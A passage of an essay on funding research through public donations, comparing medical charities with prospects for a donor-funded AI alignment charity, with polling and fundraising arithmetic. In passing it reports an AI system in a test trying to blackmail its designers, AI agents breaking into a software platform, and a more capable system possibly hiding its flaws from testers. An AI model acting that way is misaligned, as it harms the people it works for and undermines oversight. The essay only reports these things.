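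Its leaders had tried to find out in advance whether donors would stay. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for them, and Columbia University researchers interviewed 1,000 members of the public and 234 chapter leaders. The results suggested the organisation could probably expand into other health programmes. But when it added arthritis and birth defects in 1958, presenting them with polio as the "three faces of crippling", the public was unmoved. What people tell a pollster about a future cause is therefore weak evidence of what they will give. Income rose again only in 1965, after the organisation had given up arthritis. By then it was also supporting 51 treatment centres for birth defects, so the narrower mission may not fully explain the increase.

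The movements that lasted also kept asking for donations. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) describes an experiment with Salvation Army bell-ringers outside a supermarket. When they stood at both entrances and said "Please give today", people gave nearly twice as much as when they only rang their bells. When they spoke at only one entrance, traffic through the other rose by 30 per cent. Asking works partly because people find it uncomfortable to refuse, which also helped the women who collected door to door for the March of Dimes. In a laboratory experiment, asking people to promise a gift within a week produced 50 per cent more than asking for it at once. Téléthon viewers can similarly pledge a gift and pay later.

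### Which causes attract the money

For *Common Enemies* (2019), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best assembled records of thousands of American organisations fighting hundreds of diseases. She argues that people unite against diseases that seem to threaten everyone and whose patients they don't blame. By the mid-1950s, 77 per cent of urban Americans had given money to fight tuberculosis, 70 per cent polio, 45 per cent heart disease and 43 per cent cancer. Best finds that reformers' repeated campaigns for public health in general never aroused the same enthusiasm.

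Stigma keeps money away from some diseases. Those that people associate with contagion, bad habits or mental illness attract much less campaigning, though AIDS is a major exception. According to Baghdady and Maddock, when the March of Dimes was choosing a new cause, its leaders rejected mental illness partly because they thought shame would put the public off, and old age partly because it looked like welfare.

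Campaigners also affect how governments spend. Best's *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* covers 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* (Thomas, 2012) reports that those with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more in federal research money. *The Disease Lobbies* (The Dish, 2013) gives an average of $25,000 more the next year for every $1,000 spent on lobbying.

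That ratio doesn't mean that $1,000 of lobbying buys $25,000 of research, because a disease with a promising discovery may attract lobbyists and grants at the same time. A study of 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, summarised by NYU Stern, found lobbying particularly effective when it accompanied scientific advances.

Best denies that popular diseases take money from neglected ones. In her view, people who gave dimes for polio learned to give to other causes, and without breast cancer campaigners the NIH's budget for medical research would have been smaller. This is plausible for the years she studied, when that budget was growing quickly, but it may be less true of a fixed budget. In *Budget Battles*, Best (2019) also finds that medical research beat more redistributive programmes in competition for federal money, so poorer Americans may have lost out.

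The distribution of money among cancer charities looks poor relative to the deaths each cancer causes. Northwestern University's *Many of the deadliest cancers receive the least amount of research funding* (2019) describes a study of 119 American cancer charities that each took in at least $5 million in 2015. General cancer charities received $4.59 billion of the combined $5.98 billion. Breast cancer charities received $460 million and those for liver and bile duct cancer received $5.8 million, according to AJMC's *Study finds common lethal cancers need more funding*. The study measured revenue, which also pays for patient support, publicity and fundraising, although AJMC calls these sums research funding.

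Cleveland Clinic's *Variations in Government and Nonprofit Funding Affect Cancers With High Mortality Rates* (2021) reports a later analysis of funding for twelve cancers. A correlation of 1 would mean that funding rose exactly in line with new cases or deaths, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. Charity funding had a correlation of 0.52 with new cases and 0.11 with deaths. For charity and federal funding combined, the figures were 0.74 and 0.30. With only twelve cancers, any correlation below about 0.58 could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard. The comparison therefore can't show that charity funding follows deaths less closely than government funding does.

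In Britain, breast cancer has received far more research money per death than lung cancer. *An analysis of discrepancies between United Kingdom cancer research funding and societal burden* lists £11.8 million for lung cancer, which caused 34,926 deaths, and £42.0 million for breast cancer, which caused 11,575. That is about £340 per death for lung cancer and £3,600 for breast cancer. The totals include money from several funders. Cancer Research UK now spends the same on both diseases, so specialist breast cancer charities may account for part of the difference.

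UKCRC's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* allows a wider comparison. It measures ill health in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by severity. The table below is calculated from its figures and excludes research that applies to all diseases.

| Area | Share of British ill health | Share of charities' research | Share of government research |
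|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18% | 41% | 11% |
| Heart, blood and stroke | 13% | 14% | 7% |
| Mental health | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| Brain and nerves | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Muscles and bones | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Lungs and breathing | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Infection | 4% | 14% | 24% |

Charities spend more than twice as much on cancer research as cancer's share of ill health would suggest, and less than half of what mental health's share would suggest on mental health research. Public sympathy can't be the only reason, because the charity figures include endowed foundations such as Wellcome, which don't depend on donations. The government may spend less on cancer research because charities already spend so much.

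Ill health is only one guide to where research money should go. Infection gets a lot of British research money relative to the ill health it causes in Britain, but it causes 17 per cent of ill health worldwide. Some scientists would fund the fields where discoveries seem most likely. *Rachel Kahn Best's "Common Enemies"* (Zeringue, 2019) reproduces Best's reply that money itself attracts researchers and creates opportunities, so this rule would widen the gap between rich and neglected fields. Best is right about the danger, but allocating money by deaths alone would send some of it to problems that nobody yet knows how to tackle.

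### Whether other money drives donors away

Crowding out may happen because donors give less when the government is paying, or because charities put less effort into fundraising. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) separated these two causes using tax returns from 8,062 American social-service charities between 1985 and 2002. Popular charities tend to attract both grants and donations, which can hide crowding out, so the study used statistical methods designed to remove that bias.

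They found that a $1,000 government grant reduced private giving by $727. The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which lowered gifts by $772. Donors' own reactions to the grant raised giving by about $45, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality. The charity still came out $410 ahead (1,000 − 727 + 137). In other versions of the analysis, donors' own reactions explained up to 30 per cent of the fall.

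Andreoni reports a similar pattern among more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Grants displaced private giving almost dollar for dollar, and 64 per cent of the fall in giving came from weaker fundraising. People who gave directly gave more, while income from events such as gala dinners dropped. In Britain, he and two colleagues studied over 5,000 applications for National Lottery money, comparing charities that won grants with others that had similar scores but lost. The grants didn't displace other income and seemed to attract more of it, most clearly for charities with incomes below £1 million.

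Broader reviews find that government grants have little effect on donations in either direction. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 to 0.06 between the two. De Wit and Bekkers, whose averages differed greatly between experiments and real-world data, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates were negative. A near-zero average may hide real crowding out, because many studies don't correct for a charity's popularity.

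Few of these studies concern research. The most relevant, *Government and charity funding of cancer research* (Shah, Sussex and Hernandez-Villafuerte, 2015), asked 401 British adults to imagine the government cutting its cancer research budget from £150 million to £50 million. Respondents tended to say they would give a little more, but most answers hardly changed. The Office of Health Economics, where the researchers worked, concludes that personal experience of cancer matters more. The questions were hypothetical and Cancer Research UK paid for the survey, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

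The cases fit the fundraising explanation fairly well. MIRI stopped asking the public for money after it received large gifts, and Longview stopped when it turned to rich donors. There is no evidence that small donors to either had lost interest. The Téléthon is the exception, because pledges fell after the state announced a billion francs for genetics, even though AFM was still asking for donations.

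### Scientists, patients and donors

British spending gives little support to the common suspicion that lay people prefer quick treatments to basic science. UKCRC's figures show that charities put 58 per cent of their research money into basic biology and the causes of disease, compared with 53 per cent at UK Research and Innovation, the main government research funder. Charities spent a smaller share on prevention than government funders did, at 2.9 per cent compared with 7.4 per cent at UK Research and Innovation and 13.1 per cent at government health departments. However, scientific committees make most charities' grant decisions, so these figures are better evidence of how public donations are spent under scientists' control than under lay control.

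Each kind of control has failed. Contractors in the American cancer virus programme helped judge their own work, and AFM spent most of its early basic-research money without going through its scientific council. Scientists also favour what they know. When the March of Dimes was considering arthritis, the virologist Thomas Rivers told his colleagues that a virus might cause it, which would let them use their existing research programme. Lay leaders backed genome maps at AFM and a fast vaccine trial at the March of Dimes, when a panel of specialists might have waited.

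The cases support letting lay people choose the problem while scientists with no stake in a proposal judge whether it can work. Setting priorities by a simple public measure goes further and can override scientific judgement. Thomas describes how campaigners for other diseases complained that those diseases received fewer "dollars per death" than AIDS. Politicians then pressed the NIH to match its spending more closely to mortality, though its officials preferred scientific criteria.

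Donors and the people affected by a disease can also want different things. During the polio epidemics the two groups were largely the same families. By 1960 most parents no longer had reason to fear polio, and people already paralysed had no power to stop O'Connor from ending the payments they still needed. AFM's patients and parents can stop their own board from doing the same, although they too would have to cut spending if viewers stopped watching.

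Some patients die too soon to hold anyone to account. Best points out that people with pancreatic cancer often die before they have time to tell their stories. A charity governed by patients works only if enough of them live long enough to run it and are willing to speak publicly.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

All the medical charities in the table became famous or rich, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 disease charities start and 80 use a child's photograph. If ten succeed and eight of those used a photograph, the photograph made no difference, because one charity in ten succeeded with or without it. Someone who studied only the ten successes would see photographs in eight of them and conclude that they worked. The famous cases can show that a charity succeeded without some feature, or declined despite having it, but not how much the feature improves a new charity's chances.

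Few records of failure exist. The study of 119 American charities found none with $5 million in revenue for kidney, bladder, stomach or oesophageal cancer, according to Healio's *Deadliest cancers receive less research funding from patient advocacy groups* (2019). These diseases also have identifiable victims and grieving families. More than a third of American crowdfunding appeals for health needs seem to raise nothing, according to the University of Oslo's *Author Q&A when crowdfunding overtakes healthcare*. Most of those appeals are for medical bills, so they are only a rough guide to research funding. On Experiment.com, which funds research, 52 per cent of early campaigns missed their targets.

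The eight cases also leave out quiet successes. The association of British medical research charities counts 147 charities that together paid the salaries of more than 27,000 researchers (AMRC, 2026). Few of them have had a telethon or a viral video. A study that followed every research charity from its first year, including those that closed, would be much better evidence than these cases.

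## How much a concerned public could give to alignment research

Many Americans already worry about AI, so a new charity for alignment research would not have to persuade them first. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. The very concerned group includes about 100 million people. If one in 25 of them gave $25 a year, they would provide $100 million a year.

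### What people are worried about

Alignment research mainly addresses the fear that people will lose control of AI, but pollsters also ask about jobs and about AI in general. The table combines results from Quinnipiac, Pew Research Center (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), and Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). Quotation marks show the pollsters' own words.

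| Worry | Question | Pollster, sample and 2026 date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Quinnipiac, adults, published 30 September | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Control | How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | About 80% extremely or very |
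| Jobs | Whether AI will lead to "more jobs" or "fewer jobs" in the US "over the next 20 years" | Pew, 3,488 adults, 22–28 June | 71% fewer, 5% more |
| Jobs | Whether technology could make the worker's own job obsolete | Gallup, workers, published 15 September | 27% worry |
| General | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel | Pew, same survey | 52% "more concerned than excited", 9% the reverse |
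| General | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Ipsos, 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

The survival question doesn't specify how AI would threaten people. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. If people who are very concerned about survival split the same way, about 33 million of them worry more about AI agents acting on their own, which is the problem alignment researchers work on.

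Fear for jobs has recently grown faster than general unease about AI. The share of people Pew found more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and has hardly moved since. But the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a rise from 56 to 70 per cent in a year on a similar question. An alignment charity can't raise much money from this fear, because a truck driver may lose his job to a system that does exactly what its developers intended.

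Liberals and conservatives have also begun to differ in how much they worry about extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives. This divide could limit a charity that wants to appeal to everyone, as the March of Dimes did.

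### Why worry is a poor guide to giving

People can tell a pollster they are "very concerned" without giving any money, and the wording of the question affects how many say so. Roser points out that 37 per cent took the middle answer when Pew offered one. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer to its survival question, and it asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with.

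Many worried people also see nothing they can do. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines kill people, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A charity would have to convince him that $25 made a difference, and he'd be right to doubt it, because one small gift barely changes the total funding for a public good.

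Others want the government to act. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Someone who holds that view can vote, sign a petition or write to a senator without thinking of paying for research. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Donating to a laboratory is an odd way to express that view.

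Climate change has worried the public for much longer than AI has. For years, surveys by Yale and George Mason universities have found that more than six in ten Americans are at least somewhat worried about global warming. Yet the ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate philanthropy, estimated that in 2023 foundations and individuals worldwide gave only about $9 billion to $16 billion to cut emissions, less than 2 per cent of all giving. The range is wide because nobody has good records of what individuals give.

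Climate change gets a small share of charitable giving for such a widespread worry, but alignment research would need only about 1 per cent of that money to reach $100 million. The comparison makes alignment's prospects look better than they are, though, because climate groups have had decades to find their donors, and much of the total comes from foundations and very rich people. Climate donors can also pay for things they can picture, such as a forest or a campaign to close a coal plant.

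Charitable giving has become less common in both America and Britain. Researchers at Indiana University who follow the same American families found that 66 per cent gave to charity in 2000 and just under 50 per cent in 2018. In Britain, the Charities Aid Foundation's surveys show a fall from 58 per cent of people in 2019 to 50 per cent in 2024. A new charity would be competing for a shrinking group of donors. Age may also be a problem, because Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 are more worried about AI's speed than people over 60, who have more to give and are closer to writing a will.

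### What worried people already fund

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands, wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. An undated PauseAI roadmap lists more than 2,000 members of its online chat group, over 100 volunteers and about €90,000 in the bank. PauseAI has given more than €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' projects. Its *Legal Information* includes a plan for 2026 that covers protests, volunteer recruitment, public information and policy research, but no technical alignment research. The average donation to PauseAI is unknown.

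Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, has had help from a larger organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, roughly twice the Dutch group's bank balance.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, received $45.2 million in contributions in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. Very little of that can have come from small donors. The institute's *Finances* reports just over 1,800 donations of all sizes since shortly after its founding in 2014. If each had been $690, they would have totalled $1.2 million, less than 3 per cent of the 2025 contributions. The largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk provided the money for the institute's early research grants, which were part of what it calls the first academic grant programme in AI safety.

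ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence, seems to depend on major donors too, at least in Washington. The German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists gifts to its Washington organisation totalling €110,001 to €120,000 between February and December 2025. One donor, Secure Future Research, gave an amount in the same range, so all the others together gave less than €10,000. *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* summarises a post by ControlAI's Andrea Miotti that asks for $50 million a year, which would take more than 72,000 donors giving $690 each.

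Vael Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that such groups are "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates naturally sympathizes with them, but the accounts of PauseAI and ControlAI's Washington office are consistent with the claim.

Wealthier people who worry about AI have been funding election campaigns. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) describes researchers, technology workers and individual donors backing candidates of both parties who favour stronger safeguards. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October, political committees that support AI safety had become "a major funding force" in the midterm elections. Tens of millions of dollars is several times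 what donors gave through the main public routes for AI safety in 2025. None of it funds research, which suggests that when people concerned about AI do give money, they give to politics first.

A group that campaigns on technology can build a modest base of ordinary donors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, expects €484,600 from individuals in 2026, or 20 per cent of its income, according to its *Supporters & finances*. It expects most of the rest to come from foundations.

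### Raising $100 million a year

Before any costs, raising $100 million a year would take about 145,000 donors giving $690 each, or 4 million giving $25 each. $690 is a low estimate of the average gift in 2025 to the Emerging Challenges Fund, whose donors already cared a good deal. $25 is closer to what a stranger might give.

A charity that spends a share *c* of each dollar on fundraising must collect $100 million ÷ (1 − *c*) to have $100 million left. The table applies the rates that three older charities reported.

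| Spent on fundraising | Must raise | Donors at $690 | Donors at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (French Téléthon) | $114 million | 165,000 | 4.5 million |
| 25% (Cancer Research UK) | $133 million | 193,000 | 5.3 million |
| 46% (Cystic Fibrosis Foundation) | $185 million | 268,000 | 7.4 million |

The last column is optimistic, because a $25 gift costs almost as much to ask for and process as a $690 one. Even the smallest number in the $690 column is well above the 100,000 members the Union of Concerned Scientists has after half a century. The Téléthon raises about €100 million a year from gifts averaging perhaps less than €50, but it has thirty hours of national television.

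Donors also leave. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which pools the records of thousands of American charities, has found in recent years that only a little over 40 per cent of donors give again the following year. If a charity recruits *R* new donors a year and keeps a share *r* of all its donors, the number of donors eventually settles at *R* ÷ (1 − *r*). With 50,000 recruits a year, that is about 83,000 donors if 40 per cent stay, and 250,000 if 80 per cent stay, a rate more plausible for people who pay monthly. So a charity could triple its number of donors without recruiting more people each year, if it persuaded donors to set up regular payments.

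The next table starts from an estimate, extrapolated from a Quinnipiac poll, that 100 million Americans are very concerned. Every input is an assumption, and none of the columns is a forecast.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the very concerned who give | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Donors | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Average yearly gift | $200 | $150 | $100 |
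| Raised | $2 million | $15 million | $100 million |
| Spent on fundraising | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Left for research | $1.1 million | $11 million | $88 million |
| Donors who give again next year | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| New donors needed each year to stand still | 6,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 |

The low case needs almost five times as many donors as the Emerging Challenges Fund attracted in four years. The middle case needs a membership as large as the Union of Concerned Scientists', and would provide about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety and related work in 2026. The high case needs something like a telethon, with costs as low as the Téléthon's and donors far more loyal than usual. All three cases assume that the money goes to research, so if the charity spent half on campaigning, as its donors might prefer, research would get half as much.

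Donors outside the United States would add to these totals, and people who are less than "very" concerned might give too. But the low case seems the better starting point for planning, because no organisation has shown it can raise even that much for alignment research from gifts averaging $200.

### What could raise or lower giving

A serious accident would probably raise giving the most. Membership of the Union of Concerned Scientists surged after Three Mile Island. Warnings alone seem to do less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, 53 per cent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55 per cent in March. People who gave after an accident might leave as quickly as the Ice Bucket Challenge's donors did, unless a charity was ready to ask them for monthly donations within days. If the government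 responded by announcing a large research programme, some people would conclude that their money was no longer needed.

A trusted leader might help, but it is hard to say who that would be. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll, and Labow reports that 39 per cent think neither main party can be trusted to handle AI well. A politician would put off many of the people a charity needs. Franklin Roosevelt tried to limit this problem by making the polio foundation non-partisan. A scientist with no ties to the companies would be a better choice.

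Matched gifts are easier to arrange, because alignment already has rich supporters. If one of them matched every dollar, the charity would need only half as many donors, or about 73,000 giving $690 each, before costs. But the supporter's gift has to depend on what the donors give. If donors discovered that the supporter would have given the same amount anyway, they would have good reason not to trust the next offer.

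AI companies' wealth could either discourage small donors or motivate them. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports a pledge that would make almost any household's gift look pointless. Many people will also think, fairly, that companies which create a danger should pay to prevent it. But so few people trust those companies that a charity could appeal to donors by refusing the companies' money and funding researchers they don't pay. Nobody seems to have tested which argument affects donors more.

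Large existing donors are a more certain problem. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Replacing it would take about 33,000 people giving $690 each. When one grantmaker can give that much, an organisation's director has little reason to spend months writing to the public. The crowding-out studies suggest that grants reduce donations more because charities ask less often than because donors lose interest.

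Time may be the greatest difficulty. Gates thinks the window for slowing AI is probably short, and that extra funding would be useful in "weeks, not months". A charity that recruited 50,000 people a year and kept 80 per cent of them would have about 122,000 donors in its third year, still short of the 145,000 it needs before costs. Money from wills, Cancer Research UK's largest source, would take decades to arrive. If the decisive years come before 2030, small donors are therefore unlikely to provide much research money unless an existing organisation with a large membership takes up the cause. If the problem lasts for twenty years, a charity that started recruiting monthly donors now could be paying for a useful amount of research about ten years from now.

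## Whether public donations would distort the alignment agenda

If ordinary people gave tens of millions of dollars a year, alignment researchers might favor work that appeals to those donors. Agenda distortion occurs when the need to attract or keep donors shifts money away from the research that best serves the stated goal. Nobody knows which alignment research best serves that goal, so the practical comparison is with today's agenda, which a few major donors and AI companies have largely set.

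### The agenda that already exists

AI companies choose their own alignment projects partly to suit their products. Outside the companies, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the grants that Manifund counted for 2025, so researchers have a strong reason to propose what Coefficient's staff like.

Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that other donors could correct Coefficient's blind spots. For example, some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not suit Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money. Many of Coefficient's main grantees also want to get only a minority of their income from any single source. A group with such a limit can accept more from Good Ventures only when it raises more elsewhere.

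Others in the field go further and complain that several of its founders could no longer get a grant from its largest funder. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, relies on funding from Coefficient. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient is expected to be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes.

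Coefficient's leaders defend large private donors by pointing to their freedom to act. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that philanthropy can take risks under uncertainty, while governments have to justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that government won't move as fast on AI and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. These are good arguments for having philanthropy, but they don't show that one foundation should supply most of it. A public fund would have less of this freedom because it would have to explain itself to its donors.

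Public donations could be spent quite badly and still do as much good per dollar as additional spending by Good Ventures. In 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, meaning the last one it thought worth making. A public fund could therefore waste half its money at the low end of that range, or four-fifths at the high end, and still match the marginal grant. However, Coefficient was trying to recruit donors when it gave these figures, and it has since roughly tripled its spending, so it may have funded some of the best of these projects itself. A public fund that relied on Coefficient to find these projects would also be relying on the judgement it was supposed to balance.

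If a public fund chose badly, major donors could partly compensate by moving their own money to whatever the public neglected. They would find it harder to replace researchers the fund had drawn away from that work. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so if the fund paid a good theorist to work on demonstrations instead, other donors would have less theory to fund.

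### How donors' tastes could change the research

A test in which an AI system tries to blackmail its designers makes a better fundraising appeal than a proof about when a system will accept correction. If such tests bring in donations, a charity has a reason to pay for more of them. In the closest case, the study of Experiment.com proposals, members of the public based their explanations of a project's likely benefit much more on the importance of the problem than on the science. But they were judging single projects. Donors to a pooled fund don't choose projects, so the fund can pay for work that isn't in its appeals. The Téléthon showed viewers sick children and used their donations to pay for maps of the genome.

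Major donors like visible results too. Coefficient Giving's list of successes includes public data on AI trends and tests of whether AI can hack computers. More theoretical work can struggle to get funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to Manifund. However, a major donor can direct money to theoretical work with one decision, as Coefficient did when it backed a new mathematics institute.

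A research charity might also drift into campaigning because it attracts new donors and can make headlines within a week. The American Cancer Society's leaders lobbied Congress heavily, but for research money. Most AI campaigners ask for limits on AI, so succeeding would not bring in much money for research. Small donors probably didn't cause the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to move from research to campaigning, because MIRI scaled back its research during six years in which it made no public appeal. Campaigning is a distortion only if the charity has promised something else, so people who gave for alignment research have a right to object, but those who gave to reduce the danger from AI may be glad to fund it.

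Mary Lasker's allies told President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and Lasker lost influence when no cure arrived within a few years. Alignment fundraisers are more likely to predict the date of a disaster than of a cure. If that date passes without a disaster, donors may decide the fear was mistaken, even if research helped to prevent it. A date can also skew the choice of projects, since a ten-year programme looks useless to someone who expects a catastrophe in three. One team at Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates. A charity whose appeals all named the same year would struggle to justify funding slower work.

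Political polarisation among donors could reinforce itself. If most donors were liberals, the charity would learn which letters liberals answered and send more of them. Conservatives would leave, and it would become easier to raise money for research on a subject that one party cared about than for research on deceptive AI. Franklin Roosevelt faced a milder version of this problem when he moved his polio charity away from his birthday dances. But both parties opposed polio and no industry profited from it, whereas AI companies have money and political allies. Today's donors aren't politically neutral either, as Good Ventures' fit with conservative groups shows. A fund with supporters in both parties might therefore broaden the agenda, but one that depended on a single party would probably narrow it.

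People who can't judge research often trust a person instead, and may then treat criticism of that person's approach as an attack on the cause. Basil O'Connor had this authority at the March of Dimes when he hurried Jonas Salk's vaccine into a trial. But he also funded a rival vaccine, and the trial could have proved him wrong. Supporters of an alignment leader would have no such trial to change their minds. Major donors also back individuals. Coefficient's grant to Resolution, an organisation led by one researcher, may be a good bet, and it is far larger than any grant a public fund could make.

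Unstable income does the most damage to long projects. In 2020, Cancer Research UK cut grants it had already awarded because it could not hold its fundraising events. Many alignment projects take months rather than years, which makes them less vulnerable than cancer research. But alignment researchers who lose their salaries can often find better-paid jobs at AI companies, and they may not come back.

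Major donors' giving varies as well. Manifund reports yearly totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) of $33 million, $41 million, $35 million and $64 million from 2023 to 2026. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that from 2019 to 2024 the fund reached or passed the top of its own estimate in eight of eleven rounds, but recipients could not have planned on totals that high. A hundred thousand monthly donors might be steadier than one rich person, if the charity could recruit them, because they are unlikely to all change their minds in the same week.

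Finally, some alignment research makes AI more capable. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers. Companies used it to turn programs that continued a piece of text into chatbots that people would pay for. The nearest earlier case is in nuclear power, where the American regulator let companies use less cautious calculations after tests showed that emergency cooling worked better than the official models predicted. But those tests were of a kind of reactor that already existed, while a new alignment method may help a company build a stronger system.

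Small donors don't particularly favour research of this kind, but they would have trouble recognising it, because a report that a system now follows instructions better sounds like purely good news. Companies have much more to gain from such research, and some existing funders support both alignment research and work to make AI more capable. According to Manifund, the foundation Schmidt Sciences is one of them.

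### No vaccine trial

All these risks are harder to correct in alignment than in medicine, because donors can't find out whether the research worked. In 1955 a parent could read the results of the polio trial, but alignment donors could conclude very little from years without an AI disaster.

Suppose donors think a research programme is equally likely to work or to be useless. Over the next five years there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it is useless and a 5 per cent chance if it works. If five years pass without a disaster, the probability that the programme works becomes

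0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51.

The donors began at 50 per cent and have ended at 51. Even a disaster would only lower the figure to 33 per cent.

Researchers can run smaller tests in which one team hides a flaw in an AI system to see whether another team's method finds it. Schmidt Sciences is running a competition between attackers and defenders on methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems. Success in such a contest is evidence about today's systems, but a more capable system might hide its flaws in ways that nobody thought to test.

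Donors to alignment research will therefore have to judge a charity mainly by how it makes decisions, and the safeguards will have to provide some of the assurance that the polio trial gave.

### Safeguards at three existing funders

The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, has the strictest rule about where its money comes from. Manifund reports that Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments and political parties active in AI policy. Refusing employees' money is expensive, since Anthropic's staff alone have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. But Astralis takes no unsolicited applications and publishes no totals on its website, so outsiders can check its funding sources more easily than how well it spends the money.

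Coefficient has a different rule, because it also invests in companies working on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026 it said that by default the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets, and that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would keep them. Coefficient can then argue for an AI law without gaining or losing from its effect on those companies. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had no such protection while it held royalties on Vertex's drugs. The rule doesn't cover other AI shares that Coefficient's donors may own.

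Another of Coefficient's arrangements limits how much a recipient depends on it. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20 per cent of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). The cap protects GiveWell's staff from losing their jobs if they annoy one donor. It doesn't apply to the money GiveWell directs to other charities. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026).

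At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions but gives few people a chance to catch mistakes. Coefficient publishes a database of its grants, though on 1 November it still left out the large grants to Resolution and Redwood.

SFF was designed to stop any one adviser from controlling the money. Its advisers, called recommenders, each draw a curve for every applicant showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The funders decide how much weight to give each recommender, and software calculates the grants from the curves and weights. If a recommender's curve for a laboratory falls to zero at $1.7 million, that recommender's share of the budget can't raise the laboratory's total above $1.7 million.

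One recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours, that the software had many bugs, and that applicants waited five months for a decision. The recommender read no application in full, and other recommenders often used AI summaries. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, and that a faster scheme had approved more than $8 million in April and May. The critic still guessed that the grants achieved over half of what a better system could have done with the same budget.

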